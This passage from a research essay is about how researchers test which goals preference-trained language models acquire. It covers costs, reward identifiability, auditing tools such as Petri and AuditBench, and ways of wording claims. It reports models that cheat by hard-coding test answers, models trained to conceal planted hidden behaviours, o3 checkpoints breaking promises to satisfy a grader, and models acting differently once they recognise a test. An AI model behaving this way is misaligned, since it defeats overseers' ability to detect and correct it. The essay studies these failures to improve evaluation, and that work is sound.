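Scoring the training data would cost more. For every prompt, Sheshadri and colleagues sampled six answers and ran two classifiers on each, one to see which biases could have applied and one to see which did. They then paired the two best answers with the two worst. If this yields two pairs per prompt, 10,000 pairs require 60,000 classifier calls. Each call includes the full list of biases, so it might use 2,500 tokens. The total would be 150 million tokens, or $750 at the assumed price, which is 15 times the cost of the training. A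 cheaper classifier would reduce the difference.

The team also saved engineering time by reusing the original study's synthetic documents and leaving out its reinforcement learning, which can require complex infrastructure with limited open-source support. A group that proposes a new reinforcement-learning method can't leave out reinforcement learning, because it wants to test that method.

### 460 fine-tunes to map side effects

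Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested how training a model on one value affects its other values. They took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, such as giving honest feedback on creative work or not moralising. Existing preference datasets had enough suitable pairs for 49 of them. They trained each of four base models, with 7B to 32B parameters, on one value at a time, using DPO for those 49 values and supervised fine-tuning for all 66. This took 196 DPO runs and 264 supervised runs, or 460 in total. Another 64 runs used combinations of six values.

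The tests were scenarios in which two values called for different actions. A user might want a definite yes or no about pruning roses when an honest adviser would admit to being unsure. An LLM judge scored how well the model's action fitted each value. For every pair of values, the researchers calculated how far training on one had moved the model towards or away from the other. A score of 1 means training closed the whole remaining gap to the other value, and −1 means the model no longer followed it at all.

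Training on one value also had large side effects on others. In Qwen-3-8B after DPO, it closed an average of 0.33 of the gap for the target value and moved the other values up or down by an average of 0.18 on the same scale. A developer who measured only the target value would have missed the changes in the others.

Running 460 fine-tunes for every new method is impractical, so Liu and colleagues also tried to predict the side effects before training. Predictions from comparing the written descriptions of two values had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the measured effects. Methods based on the model's activations reached 0.45, while the maximum is about 0.89 for any predictor that assumes value A affects value B as much as B affects A. One activation-based method takes the model's average activations on answers that support a value and subtracts the average on answers that oppose it.

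The cost of a goal test depends partly on which rival goals researchers choose to test, and this result suggests that choosing them by reading descriptions will miss many that matter. An activation-based map could narrow the search without fine-tuning the policy. The maps were similar across models and training methods, with an average correlation of 0.84, so one group might be able to reuse another's. But a correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the variation unexplained, so researchers who use a map to choose goals would still need to run the test.

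The study shows that as a test grows, judging can take much more compute than training. By the rule of thumb, the 460 training runs need about 120 GPU-hours at 1,000 tokens per example. Scoring the 460 models on 11,188 scenarios takes over five million judgments, and the 27B judge the researchers used needs about 190 GPU-hours to read that much text. Before training anything, they also had the judge compare 334,610 preference pairs on each of the 66 values. These 22 million judgments would take about 830 GPU-hours, almost seven times as many as the training.

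Real jobs would take longer, perhaps four times as long, which brings the total for the three items to around $14,000. The labelling alone would have cost $110,000 with a commercial judge at $5 per million tokens. The team instead ran an open-weight judge, Qwen-3.6-27B, on computing power from their universities, AMD and Google. They had first compared it with the commercial models that an earlier version of the pipeline used, and found that it wrote harder scenarios.

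Much of the remaining work was cleaning the data. The pipeline generated about 40,000 scenarios, but only 11,188 passed quality filtering. Many simulated users also mentioned an essay or other document that wasn't there, because the model that was supposed to write it had refused and its refusal had ended up in the user's message. The researchers found 1,240 contaminated messages, fixed 952 and dropped the rest. A fault like this can distort a result without causing an error message, so someone has to read the data to find it.

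### Looking inside the model

Evidence from a model's internals can be far more expensive than any of these tests, or quite cheap, depending on the tool. The expensive kind is the sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into parts that people can try to interpret. It takes the list of activations x at one layer and computes a much longer list,

f(x) = σ(Wx + b)

where W and b are learned and σ sets all but a few entries to zero. It then rebuilds x from the few that remain. Each entry, or feature, corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, and researchers guess its meaning from the texts that switch it on.

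Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) is a collection of more than 400 such autoencoders for two open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Producing it took about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, not counting the compute a larger model used to generate labels for that training, and required storing about 20 pebibytes of activations. Pretraining uses trillions of tokens. Even if Gemma 2 9B had been trained on only one trillion, 15% of its training compute would have been enough to train on 2,500 times as many tokens as a preference-training run on 60,000 pairs of 1,000 tokens each.

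Its successor covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), building it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters. No university group could do that work for a paper on preference learning, but none needs to, because both collections are free to download.

An autoencoder learns its directions from one model, and preference training changes that model's weights and therefore its activations. The new policy may use a direction that the autoencoder never learned, or use a familiar direction for a new purpose. A group can compare how accurately the autoencoder rebuilds activations from before and after training. A large increase in error suggests a poor fit, but a small average error doesn't guarantee a good one, since a goal might occupy one direction among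 thousands and affect only a few answers.

A group can also fine-tune an existing autoencoder instead of reusing it unchanged or training a new one. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) did this for the chat versions of Gemma 3 in *Gemma Scope 2*, starting from the autoencoders for the pretrained models and fine-tuning them on the chat models' own responses. Earlier work at Google DeepMind had suggested that most features carry over from a pretrained model to its chat version. The autoencoder may need even less adjustment for a policy that has moved only slightly from its starting model, though a group would have to check.

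Sheshadri and colleagues tried the option that needed the fewest resources. They took an autoencoder that the company Goodfire had trained on the original Llama 3.3 70B and applied it to their final model without adjusting it. They added up each feature's activation over the prompts in their DPO data and examined the 20 strongest features. One of them, number 30277, was active where the model exploited a bias, whether it was recommending a film or writing a number with needless decimals. It was also active on the training documents about reward models.

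So a reused autoencoder can find a relevant feature. But in the original model, that feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text, including some about machine learning, so a label based on that model would have pointed to the wrong topic. The researchers also knew which biases to look for, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped someone who didn't. They did not report switching the feature off to see whether the exploitation stopped, so the finding links the feature to the behaviour but doesn't establish that it causes it.

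Simpler tools don't need an autoencoder. Liu and colleagues' method of subtracting averages requires a few thousand short answers and no new network. Researchers can add the resulting direction to the activations and see whether the model's behaviour shifts, as Liu and colleagues did to choose a layer. McDougall and colleagues themselves describe full sets of autoencoders as resource-intensive compared with such methods. A university group can get some evidence from a model's internals about one suspected pair of goals with a few GPU-hours.

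### Tools that cut the engineering

If engineering effort were the main obstacle, the tools of the past year should have removed much of it. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced the open-source audit that Chen and colleagues later used as their final check on automated researchers' work. A person describes a scenario in a paragraph. An auditor model then plays the user and invents any tools the scenario needs, the model under test responds, and a judge scores the conversation. Anthropic argues that this replaces much of the work of building environments, writing test cases and programming a scoring system, and lets researchers test a hypothesis in minutes.

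Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the library to 181 scenarios. A nonprofit, Meridian Labs, has since taken over the tool and maintains it as Inspect Petri. The full default audit runs more than 170 scenarios of up to 30 turns, and Meridian Labs warns that it takes a few hours and a "non-trivial API spend". If each turn adds 1,000 tokens and the auditor rereads the conversation every time, it would read 465,000 tokens per conversation and 79 million over 170 scenarios, at a cost of about $400 before any discount for repeated text. That is roughly 80 times the judging cost of an AlpacaEval run, but less than the cost of two days of a researcher's time. A group that wants to examine only sycophancy can run just the sycophancy scenarios.

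Bloom, another of Anthropic's tools, suits a goal test better than Petri, which looks across many behaviours for anything worrying. Bloom takes a description of one behaviour, generates many scenarios and measures how often the behaviour occurs. Anthropic built Bloom so that researchers could skip the pipeline engineering, and Petri now includes Bloom.

Researchers using either tool still have to think of the rival goal themselves. If they ask Bloom to measure sycophancy, it will generate conversations with mistaken users. To catch a policy that merely contradicts people, they also have to ask for users who are right. In its work with Petri, Anthropic found that current models are weak at inventing strategies from scratch, and it says most of the time spent on new scenarios goes into thinking of possible behaviours.

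Researchers still have work to do after writing the scenarios. The auditor sometimes fails to carry out its instructions, and Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* advises users to drop or repeat those conversations before comparing models. If researchers change the scoring rules, they have to rescore every side of the comparison. Capable models may also notice that they are being tested. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote scenarios by hand and added a filter for implausible messages, which together reduced signs of such awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%. However, some models overlooked the opportunity to misbehave in the more realistic scenarios, so a lower rate of bad behaviour did not necessarily mean a better model.

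Open models and data have more clearly reduced the work needed for training. Liu and colleagues used openly available base models, six public preference datasets and a standard open-source training library. Sheshadri and colleagues released their model and its data. Researchers who want to check a testing method can skip training altogether by using a collection of models with planted behaviours, such as AuditBench. These collections don't help with a new preference-learning method, because researchers have to train a policy with it to learn its effects.

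Coding agents now do some of the programming, as Chen and colleagues' automated researchers did. But some of those agents cheated. An agent that builds a goal test could also make a mistake, such as letting test questions into the training data, and the result would still look normal. A person still has to check the parts of the pipeline that the conclusion depends on.

### A budget for a university group

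A group might want to compare its own variant of DPO with ordinary DPO on an 8B model. It suspects that preference training may teach the model to agree with the user, when the developers intended it to say what is true. To find out, the group builds two training sets of 20,000 pairs. In the ambiguous set, 4,000 pairs come from conversations in which the user states a correct belief and the preferred answer confirms it, so both goals fit the data. In the control set, half of those users are wrong and the preferred answer corrects them. The other 16,000 pairs are the same in both sets, and the group has filtered them to exclude conversations in which a user states a belief.

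Two methods, two training sets and five seeds make 20 runs. The test has 1,500 factual questions. The user is wrong in 500, right in 500 and gives no opinion in 500. A policy that aims at the truth corrects the users who are wrong and confirms those who are right. One that aims at agreement confirms both, and one that has learned to contradict people will do badly when the user is right. The group uses the questions without an opinion to check whether the policy can answer correctly when the user doesn't suggest an answer. It also tests the starting model, which brings the total to 21 models.

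| Item | Assumed quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 20 runs of 4 GPU-hours, tripled for pilots and failures | $720 |
| Drafting the special pairs with an LLM | 8 million tokens at $20 per million written | $160 |
| Generating answers | 31,500 answers, 10 GPU-hours | $30 |
| Judging | 800 tokens per answer, two LLM judges | $252 |
| Reading internals | Differences between average activations, 20 GPU-hours | $60 |
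| Staff | 320 hours | $16,000 |
| Total | | about $17,200 |

The staff time is three weeks to write and check the pairs and questions, two to build the pipeline, one to run it, and two to read answers and analyse the results. These are guesses, and a group that has done it before would be faster. But even if the compute cost three times as much and the work took half as long, staff would account for more than two thirds of the total cost.

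The test costs about 300 times as much as a win-rate run, which is expensive by the standard authors are used to, but it looks more reasonable compared with the cost of the whole project. If the new method took one doctoral researcher six months, or about 1,000 hours, the test would add roughly a third to a staff cost of $50,000. Using three seeds instead of five would save $288, too little to justify the change given how much results can vary between runs.

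A coding agent could lower the total cost more than cheaper GPUs would. If it cut the three weeks of building and running the test to one, the group would save $4,000, minus the agent's fees. Free GPUs would save about $800. The other five weeks, for writing and checking the cases and interpreting the answers, would be harder to shorten.

The group could also run a cheaper version with no extra training, by putting the 1,500 questions to the policies it has already trained for its paper. This would cost less than $100 in compute and show how those policies treat mistaken users. But real preference data may contain a mixture of labels that favour truth, agreement or neither, so the group would have to read through its training pairs to know whether both goals fit them.

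Compute matters more for larger models and other methods. With a 70B model, the training in this budget would cost about $6,300, and the total would rise to about $23,000. Reinforcement learning adds the cost of generating fresh answers throughout training, as well as the infrastructure that Sheshadri's team wanted to avoid. A company also can't repeat the full training of its largest model 20 times to find out how the seed affects the model's goals. It would have to run the controlled comparison on smaller models and hope that the result carries over. Mishra and colleagues' models differed widely in how readily they learned the shortcut, which is a reason for caution.

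Compute is therefore a weak explanation for the missing tests in papers that train 7B or 8B models with DPO. MetaAPO, for example, already ran several benchmarks and could have generated and judged another 1,500 answers per model. The larger obstacle would have been finding several weeks for someone to work out which other goals fitted the training data and to write questions that tell them apart.

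## How to judge the result when the true goal is unknown

Other groups can check a win rate. If a paper reports that an LLM judge prefers its model's answers 45% of the time, another group can show the judge the same answers and count again, or ask people if readers care more about human preferences. But researchers can't look up the goal that a policy acquired. A group that tests whether a policy favors truth or agreement gets several percentages, but has no model known to seek truth to compare them with. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives unknown ground truth as one reason for studying failures that researchers induce instead of those that arise naturally.

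The true goal is unknown because preference data only partly determine the reward, and because a policy can acquire a goal that differs from the reward even when the reward is known.

### Rewards that the data cannot tell apart

Let r(x, y) be the reward for answer y to prompt x, and let c(x) be any number that depends only on the prompt. Adding the two gives a second reward, r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, and for answers A and B to the same prompt c(x) cancels from that difference:

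r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

So no number of comparisons between answers to the same prompt can distinguish r from r′.

Suppose r scores two geography answers 3 and 1, and two poems 2 and 1. The formula predicts that raters choose the higher-scoring geography answer 88% of the time and the higher-scoring poem 73% of the time. If r′ matches r except that it scores every geography answer 50 points lower, both predictions stay the same, but r′ ranks the best geography answer far below the worst poem. The change doesn't affect a policy that answers one prompt at a time, because it can't choose its prompts. In a long conversation, though, the policy's answers influence what the user asks next. A policy that maximised the total of r′ would steer users away from geography, while maximising r would create no comparable incentive.

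Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how far such ambiguity extends for many kinds of data. They treat two rewards as equivalent for a data source if both would produce exactly the same data, even in unlimited amounts. For example, raters might compare whole runs of a task and choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Two equivalent rewards can then differ, at each step from a situation s to the next situation s′, by

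γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ gives each situation a number, and γ is the factor by which a reward shrinks with each step of delay. The agent receives a bonus on arriving in a situation and loses it on leaving, so over a whole run the bonuses cancel except for a starting term, which has to be the same for every starting point. Equivalent rewards can also assign any value to events that never occur in the training environment.

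The bonuses are harmless because they leave the best behaviour unchanged in every environment. Someone who sees only an agent's behaviour, without any comparisons, has a harder problem. For example, suppose an agent can take a glass of water, worth 3 points, or press a button on a drinks machine that dispenses tea or coffee with equal probability. One possible reward gives 10 points for tea and 0 for coffee, and another swaps these values. Pressing the button is worth 5 points on average under either reward, so an agent that follows the Bradley-Terry formula presses it 88% of the time in both cases. An observer therefore couldn't tell which drink the agent is after, however long they watched.

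Now suppose the owner refills the machine so that it dispenses tea 90% of the time. Pressing is worth 9 points to the agent that wants tea, which presses more than 99% of the time, and 1 point to the agent that wants coffee, which presses only 12% of the time. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the outcome probabilities of some actions change in the new environment, then for any values we pick for those actions, some reward produces those values and still fits all the old behaviour. The proof assumes that the reward can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself.

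A rater could resolve the ambiguity immediately by comparing a run that ended in tea with one that ended in coffee, so the evaluator of a finished policy may have less information about the reward than the training data contained. The evaluator can learn more by changing the environment and observing the policy again. Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments for the same reason. They also note that ambiguity matters only if the remaining candidate rewards lead to different results in the intended use. For example, a developer whose model will only ever face the original machine doesn't need to know whether the model's goal is tea or coffee.

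Their results assume unlimited data from raters or agents who follow a known rule. Real datasets are finite, and people don't follow the rule exactly, so the reward can be even harder to determine.

### A known reward leaves the goal open

Someone who knew the exact reward still would not know what goal the trained model acquired. In the drinks example, the agent's behaviour follows from its reward by a fixed formula, but training does not guarantee such a link. The CoinRun agent, for example, ignored the coin, which was its only source of reward. Even if a preference-learning group published its reward model and all its comparisons, readers would still have to test the policy to find out what goal it had acquired.

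Researchers have used three substitutes for knowing a model's true goal: small environments where they define the rival goals in advance, rewards inferred from behaviour with a stated uncertainty, and behaviours they deliberately trained into the model.

### Goals defined in advance

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in randomly generated mazes. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. Some agents trained on only one object, while others trained on one for 3 million steps and then on another for 3 million more. The main comparison included 108 agents.

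The researchers then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They used 24 objects, including a colour and two shapes that no agent had seen in training. Each agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs. Training had never required a choice between two goals, so it was unclear whether the agents would choose consistently.

Brown and Young used three quarters of each agent's object pairs to fit a Bradley-Terry score for each object, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right for 89.73% of these pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In this environment, then, an agent's preferences can be defined precisely and used to predict its choices accurately.

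Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour did. Agents were also still somewhat attracted to features of their first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them. Two agents can therefore finish training on an identical reward and still have different preferences because they started with different objects, which directly shows that the reward doesn't determine the goal. Language models also go through several stages of training, so a preference-learning paper that covers only its own dataset could miss a goal from an earlier stage.

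Brown and Young then predicted an agent's preferences from its training history. Their model uses 57 fitted numbers shared by all 298 agents in a larger dataset. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the choices of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so the theory may not yet capture the effects of order. If researchers had a similar theory for language models, they could compare test results with its predictions.

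This substitute is weak because the researchers wrote the list of possible goals themselves. They could compare every pair because their mazes contained only 24 kinds of object, each with a colour and a shape. There is no such list for a chat model, and a group that tests truth against agreement may never think of "give whichever answer is easier to explain". The findings may not transfer either. All the agents used the same type of image-processing network, which probably explains why shape was important, and Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed.

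### Inferring a reward from behaviour

A second approach infers a reward that would explain the policy's behavior. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, applied it to small language models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained each model with RLHF to continue text without toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, so they knew what the reward was. They then tried to recover it from pairs of continuations, one by the trained model and one by the original, treating the trained model's as the preferred one.

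Their inferred reward is a weighted sum, θ · φ(o), where φ(o) is a list of features that a language model computes from the text o, and θ is a list of weights. Instead of looking for the single best θ, they began with a broad probability distribution over possible weights and updated it with Bayes' rule:

p(θ | data) ∝ p(data | θ) · p(θ)

The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of the data for each candidate reward. A wide final distribution over rewards means many rewards fit the behaviour. The researchers split the data into five rounds and started each round from the result of the previous one. With the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the distribution narrowed in every round, and the inferred reward became better at picking out the trained model's text.

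The inferred reward was then used to train the original model again. With the reward from later rounds, toxicity fell about as much as it had with the classifier. With the reward from the first round, the model exploited the reward by drifting off topic, repeating itself and cutting sentences short. Retraining provides useful evidence because a reward that only described old behaviour might not have produced the intended behaviour in a new training run.

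The stated uncertainty is less reliable, because it can look small even when the data cannot separate two explanations. Suppose two features, "contains no insults" and "sounds polite", always occur together in the data. Weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 then fit equally well, so the data fix the sum of the weights but not how it is divided. To keep the calculation manageable, Bou and colleagues treat the uncertainty in each weight as independent of the others, and this approximation can't represent a known sum with an unknown division. In a simple Gaussian case where each weight starts with a variance of 1 and the data measure the sum with a variance of about 0.01, the difference between the weights keeps its full variance of 2, but the approximation would put it at 0.02.

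The distribution also covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the chosen features. If the policy follows something more complicated, more data can narrow the distribution around a wrong reward. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that this form is restrictive and that the features may miss important structure. They found that uncertainty rose with distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989, and took this as a sign that the method flags unfamiliar inputs. Much of that correlation arises because the variance of a weighted sum grows as the features become more extreme.

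An inferred reward can still help researchers find rival goals to test. For instance, its weights might suggest that the policy avoids wording the classifier flags, whereas its developers wanted it to avoid cruelty. Checking whether the policy writes cruel sentences in polite language would distinguish the two goals.

### AuditBench

Researchers can also plant a behaviour in a model, so that they know the answer, and check whether someone who hasn't seen the training data can find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest collection of such models described here so far, with 56 based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others, such as a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions or praise reserved for people who work at Anthropic, need a particular context.

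The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained one set of models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other on 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. Many of the resulting models admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. For this they used either supervised fine-tuning on answers that did not reveal the behaviour or Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from individual answers marked as good or bad. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession produced 56 models.

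Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on conversations confessed in response to about 9% of test prompts before the training against confession, and models trained on documents to about 51%. Training against confession with KTO reduced these rates to about 1% and 2%, but the models still displayed their planted behaviours more strongly than the original Llama model.

An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then examined each model and submitted up to ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An LLM judge counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right. The investigator could always chat with the model normally, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. The team ran each configuration 16 times on every model, or 896 runs per configuration.

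| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper model writing many varied inputs | 58.0% |
| Messages the model writes from the user's side, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Answers whose opening words the investigator supplies, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
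| Summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Answers from a model steered towards honesty through its activations | 22.3% |

The helper made the difference because the investigator used the basic tools badly. In two thirds of the runs where it could give the model raw text to continue, it never did so. Petri's default scenarios mostly offer opportunities for sabotage, which has little to do with the 14 behaviours. Even so, the Petri summaries helped the investigator identify one behaviour that matters for preference learning, deferring to users who are wrong. It found this in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries and in 17 with ordinary chat. But it found a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs with the summaries, compared with 60 without them. Investigators that read the summaries asked the model far fewer questions and often followed leads from Petri instead of their own.

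Tools that read or alter the model's activations helped with only some models. For models trained on documents and then given supervised training against confession, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with ordinary chat to 46.9% with such a tool. For the corresponding models trained on conversations, it barely changed, from 33.5% to 34.4%. For models that had gone through KTO, these tools lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. In one favourable case, a sparse autoencoder raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8, but a helper with the right kind of prompting raised it to 15.

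How the researchers planted the behaviour mattered as much as which tool the investigators used. Averaged over all tools, investigators succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group, models trained on documents and then given supervised training not to confess. They succeeded 22.2% of the time with the hardest group, models trained on conversations and then with KTO. In that group, 9 of the 12 extra tools did worse than ordinary chat.

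Sheshadri and colleagues also found that investigators often saw relevant evidence but failed to reach the right conclusion. One model wrote programs that passed tests by hard-coding the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features about programming problems, but investigators asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Checking a suspicion was easier than forming the right one. A preference-learning researcher who already suspects that a policy agrees with users therefore has an easier task than an AuditBench investigator, who starts with no suspicion.

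At these detection rates, a clean audit may be only weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour of this kind. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model has one, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit catches 58% of such behaviours, a clean result lowers the chance to 9.5%. If it catches 22.2%, a clean result lowers the chance only to 16.3%. The false-alarm rate is unknown, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour and an audit counted as successful if just one of its ten guesses was correct.

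AuditBench also tests for behaviours rather than goals. The researchers trained a model to defer to users and checked that it does, but they don't know whether it acquired the goal of pleasing users, avoiding arguments or playing the fictional character that the documents describe.

### Goals that nobody planted

A test that finds planted behaviours might fail on goals that arise in ordinary training, because narrow fine-tuning can leave traces that make planted behaviours easier to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) gave ordinary web text to 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects and compared their activations with those of the original models. The average difference over the first few words often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. In a model that had acquired a preference for cats from sequences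 of numbers, the difference pointed to the word "cat", even though the text had nothing to do with cats.

An AI agent that could see these differences and ask five questions identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could ask 50 questions but couldn't see the differences did so for 39%. The traces seem to come from overfitting to a subject that every training example shares, which the model learns to keep active all the time. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents could no longer reliably identify more than the general topic. The broad fine-tuning that turns a language model into a chat model left few or no traces. So a tool that succeeds on narrowly trained models may be detecting something that real preference training doesn't leave.

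Mixing in other text sometimes weakened the planted behaviour too, which might explain part of the change. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by training models with different methods until they showed a planted habit about equally often. The habits were harmless, such as preferring Italian food or mentioning submarines in military contexts. One method, especially relevant to preference learning, repeated the DPO stage of an open model's original training with part of the preference data changed to include the habit. Tools that read activations often worked less well on these models than on ones fine-tuned afterwards on the habit alone. They worked much less well on models that had learned the habit by imitating another model. The experiments used models of about 1 billion parameters, and the ranking of methods varied with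 the habit and the tool.

Prompting has a similar problem. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), audits without access to activations succeeded more often on models whose outputs stated their planted bias more often, with a correlation of 0.79. A goal that arises by itself may never appear in the model's descriptions of itself. But AuditBench's models were trained to conceal their behaviour, and a model that became sycophantic by accident might not hide it. AuditBench's success rates could therefore be too high or too low for natural goals. They are best used as a minimum standard, because if a method can't find a planted tendency to agree with users, its failure to find a natural one is very weak evidence that none exists.

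*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) combined that kind of check with a test of a goal that nobody had planted. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether models acquire the goal of satisfying the grader, the automated process that scores their answers in training. A model with this goal behaves identically to one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

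To separate the two, they fine-tuned copies of the same model on opposite sets of synthetic documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and company leaders who value honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. After checking the method on models with known aims, the researchers applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

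The documents might have made the later version more obedient to any authority they mentioned. Højmark and colleagues checked for this with coding tasks in which authorities disagreed about style. As training progressed, the model increasingly followed the grader's preference over that of users or company leaders. The model's choices changed little when the conflict didn't involve the grader, so general obedience is a poor explanation.

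The gap between the two copies is better evidence than either rate alone. In the early version, both sets of documents made broken promises less common, probably because they drew attention to honesty. The results also come from copies the researchers had altered, and the o3 versions they started from were not the released product. But the study shows that researchers can apply a separating case to a natural goal in a large language model.

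### Does a chat model have goals at all?

Højmark and colleagues partly agree with the objection that a chat model has no stable aim, only many habits that depend on the prompt. They point out that a model may try to satisfy users in ordinary conversation but reason about graders when it does tasks that resemble its training. They therefore attribute reward-seeking to a model on a specified set of inputs instead of to the model as a whole.

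Researchers can also measure whether a policy's choices are consistent. Suppose a policy puts accuracy ahead of politeness in 73% of cases and politeness ahead of brevity in 73%. If a single set of scores explains its choices, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that it will put accuracy ahead of brevity in 88%. A result close to 50% would mean that no single set of scores describes the policy, and researchers should stop looking for a single goal on those inputs. Brown and Young's agents mostly passed this kind of check, but that isn't enough reason to assume that chat models would.

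A test case where two candidate goals predict different behavior is useful even if the model follows neither goal consistently. Suppose the model confirms users' mistakes in 80% of medical conversations but only 10% of geography conversations. Then "agree with the user" better describes its behavior in medicine, and "say what is true" better describes its behavior in geography. A developer can act on that difference without deciding whether the model has a goal in any deeper sense.

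The objection that only behaviour matters is a good argument against speculating about a model's inner life, but it supports testing acquired goals, which summarise behaviour across situations. If an evaluator had tested o3 only with documents that described an honest grader, the late version, with 9% broken promises, and the early version, with 24%, would both have looked honest. They behaved very differently when the grader's supposed preferences changed. Such changes matter for behaviour in use unless the model will only face situations like the ones already tested.

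### When a model notices the test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in use. In examples that Højmark and colleagues selected, one model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that choice. GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the user and the grader as a test and wrote the code as the user wanted. Both models would look loyal to users, although the first was reasoning about the grader.

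For this reason, Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs through fine-tuning instead of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt. Both copies of the model then saw the same task. If both recognised it as artificial equally often, recognition alone could not explain a gap between 87% and 9%. Recognition could still shrink the gap, so a small difference between copies is weaker evidence than a large one.

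The group that tests truth against agreement can use the same principle. It can write the conversations with correct and mistaken users in the same style, so that only the user's claim differs. It can also present each question once as an obvious exam and once inside a realistic request for help. If the policy corrects people in the exams and agrees with them elsewhere, the group has found a rival goal, something like "tell the truth when someone is checking", and should report it. If the results match, they rule out sensitivity to the cues that the group varied, but the policy may still respond to others.

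Some developers now directly measure whether models recognise that they are being tested. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an AI auditor put models through 16 scenarios of up to 60 turns, and another model checked their reasoning and answers for signs of this recognition. This method can detect recognition only if a model reveals it in writing, so a low rate of detection doesn't prove that the scenarios seemed real to the models. Bad behaviour is also hard to interpret when a model recognises a test, because it may think it is taking part in fiction.

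### Wording a claim to match its evidence

The developers of Beam describe their result narrowly. Their audits measure how often a model takes an opportunity to weaken a control over itself in a constructed scenario. They add that this doesn't establish what the model would do in deployment. Authors of preference-learning papers can be equally precise:

| Result | A claim it supports | A claim that goes too far |
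|---|---|---|
| An LLM judge prefers the new policy in 60% of comparisons | "The judge preferred our answers to the baseline's" | "Our policy is better aligned with human values" |
| The policy corrects 450 of 500 mistaken users and confirms 450 of 500 who are right | "On these questions, its answers fit 'say what is true' better than 'agree with the user'" | "The policy is honest" |
| No violations in 300 independent test conversations | "The rate in conversations like these is probably below 1%" | "The policy has no harmful goals" |
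| Training on an inferred reward reproduces the policy's low toxicity | "This reward accounts for the behaviour we measured" | "We recovered the policy's true objective" |
| An audit finds 58% of planted behaviours | "It finds 58% of behaviours planted in these ways" | "It would find 58% of all hidden goals" |

- Name both goals, and publish the cases in which they predict different behaviour. "Our policy is truthful" leaves readers guessing what the alternative was.
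- Say which inputs the claim covers. Results from factual questions in English don't extend to medical advice or to long tasks with tools.
- Report how the policy does when neither goal interferes, such as on questions where the user gives no opinion.
- Give the variation between training runs when the claim is about a method. A result from one trained policy supports a claim about that policy only.
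- When a test finds nothing, report how often it finds a similar planted behaviour and how the researchers planted it.
- State whether the model showed signs of recognising the test, and how the researchers looked for them.
- Report mixed results as mixed. If a policy corrects mistaken users 60% of the time, neither "say what is true" nor "agree with the user" describes it well, and the paper should show which topics or phrasings make the difference.

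## Why reviewers ask for win rates and what win rates show

A group that tests its model's goals still has to get its paper through peer review, where the usual evidence for a preference-learning method is a win rate. Win rates became customary for good reason, since they filled a gap in earlier evaluation. There is also a proof that, in a certain sense, preference data support no other measure.

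### From answers to a score

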